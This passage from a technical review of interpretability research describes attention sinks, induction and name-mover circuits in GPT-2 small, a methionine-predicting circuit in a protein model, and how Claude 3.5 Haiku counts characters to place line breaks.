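Setting the sink neurons to zero shortened the vectors of both BOS and repeated words. Yona and colleagues also tried a narrower edit, which leaves the neuron unchanged at the first token and gives it an ordinary value at every later token. In their examples, this prevented the failure, and scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two points in each of the three models they tested.

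The account is incomplete, because some words, such as "dust" and "bit", did not become sinks in tests on Llama 2, however often they were repeated. The convergence proof covers these words too, so their behaviour probably depends on how strongly the sink neurons respond to each word in first position.

### Sinks with other causes

GPT-2 also has a first-token sink, but it comes mainly from the learned position vectors. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that the first MLP turns the first position vector into one with a few very large entries. In most later heads, the constant query bias gives a high score to keys with those entries, whatever the current token.

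Tokens in the second half of 40-token inputs normally gave the first token 0.56 of their attention, averaged over most of the later layers. Replacing the first position vector with the second reduced this to 0.02, but setting the first token's word embedding to zero left it at 0.56. Setting the query biases to zero reduced it to 0.25.

Two more tests show that later layers use the MLP's version of the position signal. Swapping this version between the first two tokens reduced attention to the first token to 0.04, while swapping only the raw position vectors at the same point left it at 0.56. Llama 3 has no query biases or position vectors, so its attention sink cannot come from this circuit.

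Sinks can also form in deeper layers or at other tokens. Peng and colleagues report that the first-token sink emerges in deeper layers in Qwen3-4B than in Llama. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) studied 11 model families and found weaker sinks at other tokens, which form mainly in middle layers and sometimes disappear. A strong sink therefore does not always mark the first position.

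### When first-token heads appear in training

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined training checkpoints from three models with about 1 billion active parameters. Xu classed a head as a first-token head if its strongest pattern was attending to the first token and it gave that token more than 30 times its baseline attention to other tokens.

OLMo 1B had three strong induction heads after 23 billion tokens of training, when the share of first-token heads was still 0.0%. The share rose to 7.4% at 117 billion tokens and 70.3% at the next checkpoint, 264 billion. In OLMoE, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, the share rose more gradually, from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 50.8% at 419 billion. Pythia 1B already had both kinds of head at about 6 billion tokens, and the checkpoints are too far apart to show which came first.

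In Pythia, first-token heads initially appeared in layers 6 to 14, and in OLMo the checkpoint at 117 billion tokens had them only in layers 3 to 5, so they did not spread upward from the bottom of the network. Once a head became a strong first-token head, it stayed one, whereas some early induction heads later lost their pattern.

Xu found no first-token heads in layers 0 and 1 at any checkpoint and calls this an architectural property. However, nearly all heads in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B attend strongly to BOS, which is evidence against a general rule. Xu's test sequences were random tokens and seem to have had no BOS token, which could explain the difference.

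BOS also makes the sink form sooner. Peng and colleagues trained models with about 1 billion parameters and measured sink rates of 36% with BOS and 10% without it after 20 billion tokens. After 100 billion tokens, the rates were 77% with BOS and 80% without it. They suggest that a sink forms more easily on BOS because the prediction there is always the same, so the first token's vector needs to hold less information about a particular word.

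### How a protein model finds the first residue

A model can also recognise the first position by its distance from BOS. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, traced such a circuit in ESM2-8M, a six-layer model with 8 million parameters that fills in hidden amino acids (residues) in protein sequences. ESM2-8M has no causal mask, so the first token can attend to the whole sequence, and its attention output is an average, as it is for every other token. But the model uses RoPE and starts every sequence with BOS, so a head can detect the first residue by its offset of one from BOS.

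Most proteins begin with the amino acid methionine. When Jedryszek and Crook hid the first residue, the model predicted methionine in 57 of 63 test sequences, which included random and shuffled ones. The prediction depends largely on head 8 in layer 6, or L6H8 (counting layers from one). This head attends almost entirely to BOS and writes a vector that raises the logit of methionine. Blocking only its attention to BOS had nearly the same effect as removing the whole head.

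BOS is present whatever the hidden residue's position, so L6H8 needs a signal that the residue comes first. Heads in layers 1, 4 and 5 supply this signal. Most of them attend to BOS more when the hidden residue is right next to it, and they copy information from BOS into the residual stream at that residue. L6H8 then uses this information in its query (Q-composition).

Patching supports this account. Jedryszek and Crook ran the model with the hidden residue at a later position and inserted activations from a run with it at the front. Replacing the vectors at BOS had almost no effect, but replacing L6H8's rotated query made the model predict methionine in 93% of cases. The rate was 34% when they replaced only the query's content and kept the later position's rotation, and 1% when they replaced only the rotation.

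Swapping rotations shows where the query content comes from. The researchers kept the hidden residue at a later position but gave selected heads the rotation for the first position, so that these heads would compute attention as if the residue were next to BOS.

| Heads given the first position's rotation | Methionine predicted |
|---|---:|
| None | 0% |
| L6H8 alone | 0.7% |
| Three upstream heads and layer 6 | 40.7% |
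| Twelve upstream heads | 79.3% |
| All 60 heads in layers 1, 4 and 5, and layer 6 | 88.8% |

The three upstream heads are L1H8, L4H3 and L5H9. L4H3 is an exception because rotation explains only about 10% of its preference for BOS. The rest depends on information already in the residual stream.

L6H8's own rotation matters too. When Jedryszek and Crook shifted only its query rotation, methionine's lead over the other amino acids rose and fell about every six tokens, which matches the period of the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions. The query's component in this pair is about seven times longer at the first residue than at a later one they compared. Rotation cannot change a vector's length, so the difference must come from information that the upstream heads wrote.

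The circuit is also active at later positions. A minimal version of it, run in isolation, predicted methionine at 41% of the later positions tested, and at all of them without RoPE. The full model predicted methionine at none of these positions, even without RoPE at the hidden residue, because other circuits favoured other amino acids more strongly.

### Whether the sink is useful

One proposed use for sinks is to let a head output very little when no token is relevant. The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so the head cannot set them all to zero. It can instead put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose ordinary values have length 1 and the first token's value has length 0.05. A head that gives the first token 90% of its attention then produces an output no longer than 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145. The first token suits this role because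 every later token can attend to it.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) uses tasks that depend on a trigger to argue that softmax models need attention sinks. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 work by Barbero and colleagues in which removing the BOS token substantially harmed models trained with it.

If a model's loss rises when BOS is removed, that does not show that the attention sink itself is useful. In Peng and colleagues' tests on texts of up to 64 tokens, removing BOS raised Llama 3.1 8B's loss from 2.66 to 2.79, even though the sink remained in most layers. In Mistral, removing BOS almost eliminated the sink, yet the loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39.

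Peng and colleagues tested usefulness more directly by training 1-billion-parameter models with several designs on 20 billion tokens. *Force-sink masking* reserves some of the stream's entries for the first token and the others for all later tokens. Another method leaves the prediction at BOS out of the training loss. *Gated attention* adds a learned gate that can reduce a head's output, so the gate can turn the head off without a sink. The table shows results for two learning rates, with the average score on six benchmarks.

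| Design | Sink rate, lower learning rate | Score | Sink rate, higher learning rate | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 54.11 | 52.26 | 67.97 | 53.38 |
| Force-sink masking | 71.27 | 54.60 | 74.68 | 55.35 |
| No loss at BOS | 50.56 | 53.93 | 54.92 | 53.92 |
| Gated attention | 0.51 | 54.55 | 0.84 | 55.36 |

These results do not support Peng and colleagues' conclusion that higher sink rates consistently go with better performance. Gated attention almost eliminated the sink and scored as well as force-sink masking, and leaving out the loss at BOS improved the scores while lowering the sink rate. More plausibly, heads benefit from being able to turn themselves off, and a sink is one of several ways to do it.

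Li and colleagues instead attribute the sink to how attention averages values. Rescaling each head's output to a standard size during training suppressed the sink and reduced the loss on new text from 2.781 to 2.742, averaged over four runs of a 152-million-parameter model. Replacing the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1 also suppressed the sink, but the loss was higher than in the standard model. Removing sinks is therefore not enough to improve a model, and the benefit of rescaling may come from balancing the heads' contributions.

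The two views are partly compatible, because the mask can explain why the sink forms at the first token and the softmax can explain why heads use it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* adds that BOS may matter to the model as a whole even if many heads that attend to it are expendable.

A head that attends to the first token is not necessarily idle. In ESM2-8M, L6H8 gives nearly all its attention to BOS, and the value it copies from BOS produces the methionine prediction. One could test whether a particular head in a language model is idle by replacing only the value it reads from the first token and measuring the effect on the prediction.

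## How position feeds copying and the choice of a name

A previous-token head affects a model's prediction only if later components use its output. In GPT-2 small, later heads use this output to continue repeated text and to predict which of two people's names should come next in a sentence.

### The induction circuit

In the text "Alice Brown met Carol Dean. Later, Alice", the words and punctuation marks occupy positions 1 to 9. A previous-token head marks "Brown", at position 2, as coming after "Alice". At position 9, the induction head's query for "Alice" matches the key built from this mark, so the head attends to "Brown" and raises its logit. Only the previous-token head depends on position, because it attends one token back. The induction head matches words, so it can work at any distance.

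In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define induction heads by how they copy repeated sequences of random tokens. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that meets this definition and also handles translation. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attends to the word in an earlier version that means what comes next. Because the languages differ in word order, the offset between the current word and the attended word varies through the sentence.

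This circuit takes time to form during training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task. The time it took to develop an induction head grew with the square of the input length, so an input twice as long would need about four times the training time.

Newer models also depend on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the outputs of all induction heads to zero and tested the models on synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This shows that the models need induction heads for the task, but not how the heads find the right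 token.

### How much the simple account explains

This simple account of matching through keys leaves out much of what induction heads do, even in a small model. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* tested the account on a two-layer, attention-only model. The test kept the correct inputs to the model's two induction heads only along the routes the account describes, and replaced the inputs along all other routes with activations from unrelated text.

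The score measures how closely the loss on each token matched the original model's loss. A perfect match scores 100%, and a result no better than replacing everything that passes through the induction heads scores 0%. The measure is strict because it also counts a lower loss as an error.

| Input to the induction heads | Simple account | With other first-layer heads |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value | 64% | 86% |
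| Query | 49% | 73% |
| Key | 53% | 56% |
| All three | 28% | 49% |

In the right-hand column, other first-layer heads could also pass on the relevant token. This helped the value and the query, since a first-layer head that attends to its own token gives the induction head a second copy of that token's identity. It hardly helped the key, so the researchers concluded that the key also uses tokens further back than the preceding one. Consistent with this, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* found that some induction heads in GPT-2 small work mainly when several tokens in a row match, while others need only a short match.

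### A route through the query

An induction head could also find "Brown" without a previous-token head. At position 9, an earlier head would attend to the first "Alice" and copy its position vector. The induction head's query would then turn this vector forward by one token and match it to the key at position 2. For a sine and cosine pair of frequency ω, if *R* is the rotation for one token and *p_j* the position vector at position *j*, the score is

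$$(R\,p_1)^\top p_j=p_2^\top p_j=\cos(\omega(2-j))$$

which is highest at *j* = 2. Olsson and colleagues call this pointer arithmetic and report having seen evidence of it in GPT-2, but they give no measurements. They note that the models in their own study could not use it, because those models add no position information to the residual stream. The same obstacle applies to models with RoPE, unless their early layers compute a sufficiently precise position code.

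The published tests on GPT-2 small favour the route through the key, since Wang and colleagues found significant effects when they patched into the induction heads' keys but not their queries. Their replacement prompts contained three different names, so a head that attends to an earlier copy of the current name would have had no position to copy. The patch should therefore have disrupted the query route if the model was using it. But they patched one earlier head at a time, so other heads that copy positions could have compensated for the patched one. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines one link in the key route, from head 4.11 to induction head 5.5.

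### Redirecting head L4H11

Another experiment on GPT-2 small changed the information that L4H11 (head 4.11) passes to later heads. The model was prompted to repeat a series of strings. The last was "ninja turtle pirate", and the reply so far was "ninja". The model normally gives "turtle" a probability of 99%.

The experiment edited L4H11's attention so that the head marked "pirate", instead of "turtle", as the token after "ninja", and doubled the head's output. The model then gave "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%. The key route predicts this result, since the induction head attends to a token that the earlier head has marked as coming after "ninja". The query route does not predict it, because the edit changes neither the position of the earlier "ninja" nor the fact that "turtle" follows it.

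Without the doubling, the edit made little difference. Earlier previous-token heads, such as L2H2, still marked "turtle" correctly, and their signal may have outweighed the edited one. The query route, if it exists, would also have kept favouring "turtle". The experiment shows that L4H11 can control which word the model copies, but not how much the model normally relies on it. It also used only one prompt and a stronger signal than later heads usually receive.

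### Order in recall

If previous-token heads write a blend of several preceding tokens, induction heads should also give some attention to tokens shortly after the one they should copy. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in GPT-2-type models they had trained. Each prompt contained 500 common tokens in random order, followed by an exact repeat.

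For each head, they averaged the attention scores at each lag, which is the position relative to the earlier copy of the current token. The copy is at lag 0, and the token after it, which an induction head should attend to, is at lag 1. They selected heads whose scores were higher at lag 1 than at nearby lags. After they subtracted a general preference for recent tokens, the scores fell gradually over the later lags but showed no gradual decline on the earlier side. In the small model trained on WikiText-103, the excess score shrank to about a third of its size every three tokens.

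The key route would explain this asymmetry. In "Alice Brown met", an imprecise previous-token head leaves a strong trace of "Alice" at "Brown" and a weak one at "met". The causal mask prevents any trace before "Alice". The query route would probably blur in both directions, because a smooth position code gives similar scores to the tokens on either side of the target. Mistry and colleagues did not test these explanations.

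The models also tended to recall the tokens in their original order, and this tendency disappeared when the researchers ablated the induction heads. Position vectors seem to strengthen these heads. In five versions of the small model, the researchers multiplied the vectors by factors from 0 to 2, and larger factors gave higher average induction scores. Perplexity was 19.7 or 19.8 in every version, so the extra induction did not noticeably improve ordinary prediction.

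Many of the selected heads were weak. The heads in the WikiText model averaged 0.0024 on a measure of attention to the token at lag 1, up from 0.0007 before training. The average was 0.05 in a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, where the attention curves were often more complex. The simple three-token decline may therefore not hold for strong induction heads.

### Tracing the choice of a name

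GPT-2 small uses induction heads for a different purpose when it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct name is "Mary", which appears only once. Wang and colleagues tested the model on 100,000 prompts built from 15 sentence templates, each used with both orders of the names. The model preferred the correct name on 99.3% of them, and the average logit difference between the two names was 3.56.

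They used path patching to trace the circuit backwards from this prediction:

1. Patching into the logits showed that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 do most to favour "Mary". These *name mover heads* attend from the last token to the correct name, with an average weight of 0.59, and copy it to the output.
2. Patching into the name movers' queries revealed heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Disrupting them makes the name movers attend more to the first "John". The researchers call them *S-inhibition heads*, where S stands for the subject, "John".
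3. The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John". Patching into their values there revealed two *duplicate token heads*, which attend to the first "John", and two induction heads, which attend to the word after it, "went".
4. The induction heads' keys at "went" depend on the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11.

The previous-token heads mark "went" as the word after "John". At the second "John", the induction heads use this mark to find "went". The S-inhibition heads carry the result to the end of the text, where it keeps the name movers from attending to "John". The model uses the induction heads' output as a pointer to the earlier "John" and as a sign that the name has occurred twice. It does not need to predict "went" here.

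This circuit includes only attention heads. The model could still do the task when any one MLP layer except the first was removed, but not when all the MLPs after the first were removed. Some of the computation therefore depends on MLPs whose role Wang and colleagues did not explain.

### A name to avoid and a place to avoid

The S-inhibition heads could send the name movers two kinds of signal. A token signal would reduce their attention to "John" wherever the name occurs, and a position signal would reduce their attention to the second name in the sentence, whatever it is. In an ordinary prompt both signals apply to the same word, so their effects are hard to separate.

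Wang and colleagues separated them by running the model on the original sentence while replacing the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on another sentence. In the table, a positive logit difference means the model still prefers "Mary" to "John". The sentences are examples of the types of prompt they used.

| Sentence that supplies the S-inhibition outputs | Name to avoid | Place to avoid | Logit difference |
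|---|---|---|---:|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave … | John | Second | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Peter went to the store, Peter gave … | Unrelated | Second | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave … | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave … | John | First | −0.99 |
| When Peter and Alice went to the store, Peter gave … | Unrelated | First | −1.96 |
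| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave … | Mary | First | −3.16 |

In the fourth row, the token signal still correctly marks "John" as the name not to predict, but the position signal marks the first name, which is "Mary" in the original sentence. The model then prefers "John", so the position signal outweighs the token signal. Changing the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, while changing the token signal from "John" to "Mary" lowers it by 1.8 to 2.2.

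The two effects are nearly additive. Wang and colleagues approximate the results with

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,P+0.99\,T$$

*P* is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other one. *T* is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The formula's average error is about 7% of the original logit difference. All six measured values are higher than the formula gives, and adding a constant of 0.28 reduces the average error to about 3%. This constant is the small preference for "Mary" that remains when the two signals cancel, so nearly all of the model's preference depends on the output of these four heads.

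A similar test located the source of the position signal. The researchers replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with their outputs on sentences where the names' places were swapped. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with different names in the same places, the drop was less than 8% as large. These earlier heads therefore supply the position signal but little of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads may get the token signal directly from the second "John", which they attend to.

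### What counts as a place

The position signal does not seem to depend on absolute position, since adding a longer opening hardly changes the result. Wang and colleagues expect it to be mostly the offset between the two mentions of "John". It could also be an item index, meaning whether "John" was the first or second name. Swapping the names changes both the offset, from 6 tokens to 8, and the index of "John", from second name to first.

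The swap also changes the word after the first "John" from "went" to "and". *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes how GPT-2 small could use this word. When the first "John" comes before "and", the second "John" activates features that attend to "and" and encode that "and" followed the first "John". Later features then make the name movers attend to the name after "and". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* likewise finds that the position signal depends on whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

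If this is right, the induction heads copy the word after the first "John", as they usually do, and later heads use that "and" as a sign that the repeated name was the first of the pair. The position signal would then depend on the wording of the sentence rather than on a count of tokens or names. But the detailed feature circuit comes from individual example sentences, and it leaves open what the duplicate token heads contribute, since they attend to "John" itself and not to the word after it.

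### Replications and other models

In a later study of GPT-2 small, Munigety found the same three name movers, which supports the last part of the circuit. Head 9.9 alone still recovered 0.96 of the effect when the prompts were worded differently. These tests changed only the names and kept their positions, so they do not test the position signal.

Measurements of how well GPT-2 small does the task vary widely. In Munigety's test batch, the model preferred the correct name on every prompt. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on prompts with varied names, places, objects and sentence structures, but it may count an answer as correct only if the name scores higher than every other token. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports that the model preferred the correct name only 57% of the time and concludes that it cannot do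 the task. Xu's sentences resemble those of Wang and colleagues and Munigety, so the low result seems more likely to come from a difference in how the prompts were formatted or scored than from a real inability.

Xu's main experiment used three newer models with about 1 billion active parameters. All three gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured how often the correct name was still the model's top prediction. The table shows the change in this rate, in percentage points.

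| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Heads with a name mover pattern | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Heads with an S-inhibition pattern | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Heads with the same attention pattern can differ between models in how much they matter for the same task. Removing the previous-token heads nearly destroyed Pythia's performance but improved the other two models' accuracy. Induction heads hardly mattered in any of the three, unlike in GPT-2 small. Some of the smaller effects are uncertain. In OLMo, removing random heads from the same layers as the name movers lowered accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the 17-point drop from removing the name movers themselves is weak evidence that they matter.

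Accuracy can also miss part of the mechanism. OLMoE often ranked punctuation or a word such as "the" above both names, which counts as an error even if the correct name ranked above the wrong one. Removing its S-inhibition heads hardly changed accuracy but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so the heads still help this model separate the names.

These ablations remove a head's entire contribution, so they cannot show whether the newer models use a position signal. The large effect of previous-token heads in Pythia does not show this either, because those heads support many other computations. One could test for this signal by repeating the experiment with sentences that swap the names' places, replacing only the outputs of each model's S-inhibition heads.

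### Argument order in Python functions

In the name task, the model must avoid a place. When it writes a docstring, the text that documents a Python function, it must also follow the order of a list:

```python
def save(self, path, mode, size):
    """Write the data to disk

    :param path: where to write
    :param mode: how to write
    :param
```

The next word should be "size". Simple induction would not produce it, because the earlier copies of ":param" are followed by "path" and "mode". The model has to find "mode" in the definition and move to the next argument, which is two tokens later because a comma separates them.

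Heimersheim and Janiak traced this behaviour in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (2023). Their circuit combines heads through three levels of composition, and one head gets position information from the causal mask. Head 1.4 acts as an imprecise previous-token head in one part of the prompt and as an induction head in another.

The account is less complete than the one for names because the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance. *Docstring official*, a documentation page for circuit-testing software, notes that the two researchers measured this by patching whole heads, not the specific links between them. The result therefore supports their list of heads more directly than their account of how the heads pass information to one another.

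The tests also don't show how the model distinguishes the "mode" in the definition from the "mode" in the docstring. Copying the second token after the "mode" in the docstring would be equally wrong in the clean and corrupted prompts, so comparing them cannot show how the model avoids this error.

### From templates to ordinary text

Some parts of these circuits also work on inputs very different from the prompts researchers used to find them. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token in random sequences and also appear in the acronym circuit. Wang and colleagues' duplicate token heads find earlier copies of random tokens, and their name mover heads copy names in general.

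The evidence for how the model combines these heads is narrower. All the name templates introduce two names joined by "and", then repeat one of them, so it is impossible to tell from the swapped prompts alone whether the model uses an offset, an item index or the word "and". In ordinary text, these may point to different names.

Wang and colleagues made GPT-2 small err more often by adding a sentence that repeats the correct name. If the answer was "Mary", they inserted a remark about Mary's day, so that both names occurred twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. When the extra sentence repeated the wrong name, "John", the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length alone does not explain the failure. The circuit seems to rely on repetition as a shortcut, which fails when both names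 occur twice.

A model can also solve the template without anything like GPT-2's circuit. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) reports perfect accuracy for a one-layer model with two heads, trained only on a symbolic version of the task. With only one layer, no head can pass a position signal to a head in a later layer. Solving the template is therefore weak evidence that a model uses position in any particular way, and the case for GPT-2's position signal depends on the patching experiments.

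Even a well-tested role may be only part of what a head does. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* estimates that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's heads have several unrelated functions. Researchers examined head 1.4 of the docstring model on 5,000 prompts from its training distribution and found many more patterns than the two in the docstring circuit. Learning whether the position signal is general would require testing the same S-inhibition heads on ordinary passages with more than two names and different words between them.

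## How a model counts characters since the last line break

The copying and naming circuits rely on distances measured in tokens. Predicting line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width instead requires the number of characters since the last line break, or newline. No position encoding supplies this count, because tokens vary in length and the model receives only their identities. Yet Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adapts to the width of a text and predicts its newlines with high probability by the third line.

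In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how the model counts characters since the last line break, using prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They first tried probing and patching alone but made little progress, because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They found the right quantities with the help of an attribution graph, which shows how features excite or inhibit one another on a single prompt.

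### One line to wrap

Their main example has a limit of 50 characters, and its last line so far is:

> element with atomic number 13, also called

This line has 42 characters, so 8 are left. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 characters with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which needs only 5 characters, so it would fit.

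The limit isn't given in the prompt, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. The two lines before this one have 49 and 47 characters, so the limit must be at least 49. It must also be below 53, because one more word would have brought the first of these lines to 53 characters.

### How an average becomes a count

Token embeddings already contain information about each token's length in characters. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens of the same length, for each length from 1 to 14 characters, and found that the averages lay roughly on a circle with an added ripple.

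A head cannot simply add up these lengths, because its attention weights sum to 1 and so produce an average. The preceding newline provides a way around this by absorbing the attention that the other tokens don't receive. In a simplified version with one head, each token after the newline gets a fixed weight α, and the newline gets the rest but contributes nothing to the output. For *n* tokens of lengths ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the output is

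$$(1-\alpha n)\cdot 0+\alpha\sum_{m=1}^{n}\ell_m=\alpha\times\text{character count}$$

If each word, number and comma in the example is one token, including any space before it, the line has eight tokens with lengths 7, 5, 7, 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7, for a total of 42 characters. With α = 0.05, the newline gets 60% of the attention and the head outputs 0.05 × 42 = 2.1. The scheme works for up to 20 tokens, at which point the newline's attention reaches zero.

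The real heads in layer 0 are less exact. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the newline, then it shifts its attention to the most recent tokens. The attention left on the newline roughly indicates how many tokens the line has so far. The head converts this token count into characters using the average token length, about 4, and corrects for the lengths of the tokens it attends to. In the example, eight tokens of average length would have 32 characters, so the correction has to add about 10.

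Head L0H1 attends to the newline for about four tokens, during which its output favours counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80. After that, its output defaults to about 40, the total length of eight five-character tokens. Long tokens shift the output above 40, and short ones shift it towards 10 to 35. At "called", the output should therefore be somewhat above 40, near the true count.

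Other heads shift their attention away from the newline earlier or later, so each is informative over a different part of the line. Together, five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, meaning they explain 93% of its variation. Eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The layer 1 heads refine the layer 0 estimate using the token lengths. Attention affects the count about four times as much as the MLPs do, so Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this part of the analysis.

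### Why the count forms a curve

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but the average residual stream vectors for counts of 1 to 150 trace a curve rather than a straight line. Six directions contain 95% of the variance among these averages, and in the top three the curve resembles a helix, as GPT-2's position vectors do.

The researchers also used a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers, to find ten features that divide up the curve. Each feature responds to a range of counts, and the ranges get wider further along the line. One feature active at "called" responds to counts from about 35 to 55. Usually two features are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. The code is still approximate at this stage, since probes trained to pick out the exact count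 were typically off by 5 characters.

Each layer-0 head writes along nearly a single direction, but the sum of their outputs can follow a path that bends as the character count grows. Suppose one head's output rises from 0 to 1 over the first 20 characters, and a second head's output rises from 0 to 1 in a perpendicular direction over the next 20. The sum moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns towards (1, 1). Additional heads whose outputs change at other counts add more bends.

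If a model represented character counts along a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to distinguish. With 150 evenly spaced points, either the steps would be very small or the largest vectors would be very long, and normalisation makes the problem worse. A curve can keep all the vectors at similar lengths and separate them by direction.

Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate the counts fully but use 150 dimensions. A head with 64-dimensional queries, like those in GPT-2 small, could not keep all 150 directions perpendicular. The vector for 42 would also be as different from the vector for 41 as from the vector for 140, so a small counting error would change the vector as much as a large one. On a curve, a small error changes the vector only slightly.

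Squeezing many values into a few dimensions causes what Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Nearby counts have similar vectors, more distant ones have negative similarity, and still more distant ones are somewhat similar again. The same pattern appeared when they simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracted to its nearest neighbours and repelled by the rest.

### Detecting the end of the line

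Each newline token stores the width of the line it ends. *Boundary heads* detect the end of the current line by comparing the character count at the current token (in the query) with the width stored at an earlier newline (in the key).

If the model represented the count *i* and the width *k* as single numbers, their product would not indicate whether they were close. The product is 2,500 for a full line of width 50, but 4,200 for a line of width 100 with only 42 characters.

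On a circle, a head can rotate the count so that it matches a slightly larger width. If one character corresponds to an angle ω and the head's offset is ε characters, the score is

$$\cos\bigl(\omega(k-i-\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

which peaks when ε characters remain. The table shows this for a width of 50 and an offset of 5, using one slow circle (2.4 degrees per character) and one fast circle (12 degrees).

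| Count | Characters left | Slow circle | Fast circle | Sum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 35 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.81 | −1.00 | −0.19 |
| 42 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.80 |
| 45 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.48 |

The two circles complement each other as RoPE's fast and slow pairs do, but a weaker second peak, the ringing, remains at 15. The softmax makes this peak negligible if the scores are large enough. With the scores multiplied by 10, for example, its exponential is about 1,000 times smaller than the main peak's.

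The weights of Haiku's boundary heads fit this account. Gurnee and colleagues compared the probe directions for the count with those for the width. In the residual stream, their cosine similarity peaks at about 0.25, where the count equals the width. After one boundary head's query and key matrices transform the directions, the similarity reaches almost 1, and the peak moves to counts slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such structure.

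A single boundary head can't distinguish all the distances to the end of a line. The output of one such head, for example, is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left. Two other heads in the same layer have different offsets, and their outputs vary most over other distances, one from 10 to 20 characters and the other from 5 to 15. The sum of the three outputs separates all the distances that matter near the end of a line.

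The study does not establish how the model combines the widths of earlier lines. It might use the width of the longest line or give more weight to recent lines. In the example, comparing the count only with the last complete line would leave 5 characters instead of 8, but neither is enough for "aluminum" and its full stop.

### Comparing the space left with the next word

The boundary heads respond to the space left on the line, regardless of the next word. Late in the network, *break predictor* features combine this signal with the length of the likely next word. They activate when the word is too long to fit, and make a newline more likely and the word less likely. Other features make a newline less likely when the word only just fits.

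About 90% of the way through the network, the model represents the number of characters left on the line, *r*, and the length of the next token, *w*, along nearly perpendicular directions. It should break the line if *w* − *r* is positive. Because the directions are separate, a flat boundary can divide the cases that need a break from those that don't. In the example, 8 characters are left, so "aluminum" needs a break (10 − 8 = 2) and "tin" doesn't (5 − 8 = −3).

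Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to average vectors and applied it to real text. Its AUC was 0.91, so 91% of the time it ranked a place where a newline belonged above one where it didn't. Some of the errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word. The researchers did not work out how the model handles words that span more than one token, or cases where several words of different lengths are plausible.

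### Changing the count inside the model

To test whether the model uses the count, the researchers removed the main directions representing it from the residual stream at one early layer. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. A comparison with removing the same number of random directions showed that the effect was specific to the count.

A more precise intervention changes the count and leaves the text alone. At the end of the aluminum prompt, the researchers subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average for another count *c*:

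$$a'=a-\mu_{42}+\mu_c$$

They did this in three adjacent early layers at "called", and made a matching change at "also". Changing only the six main directions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Similar edits to the two main directions for the space left also changed the newline's probability. These results are good evidence that the model uses both quantities, though the second set of edits was tested on a single prompt.

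### Markers that spoil the count

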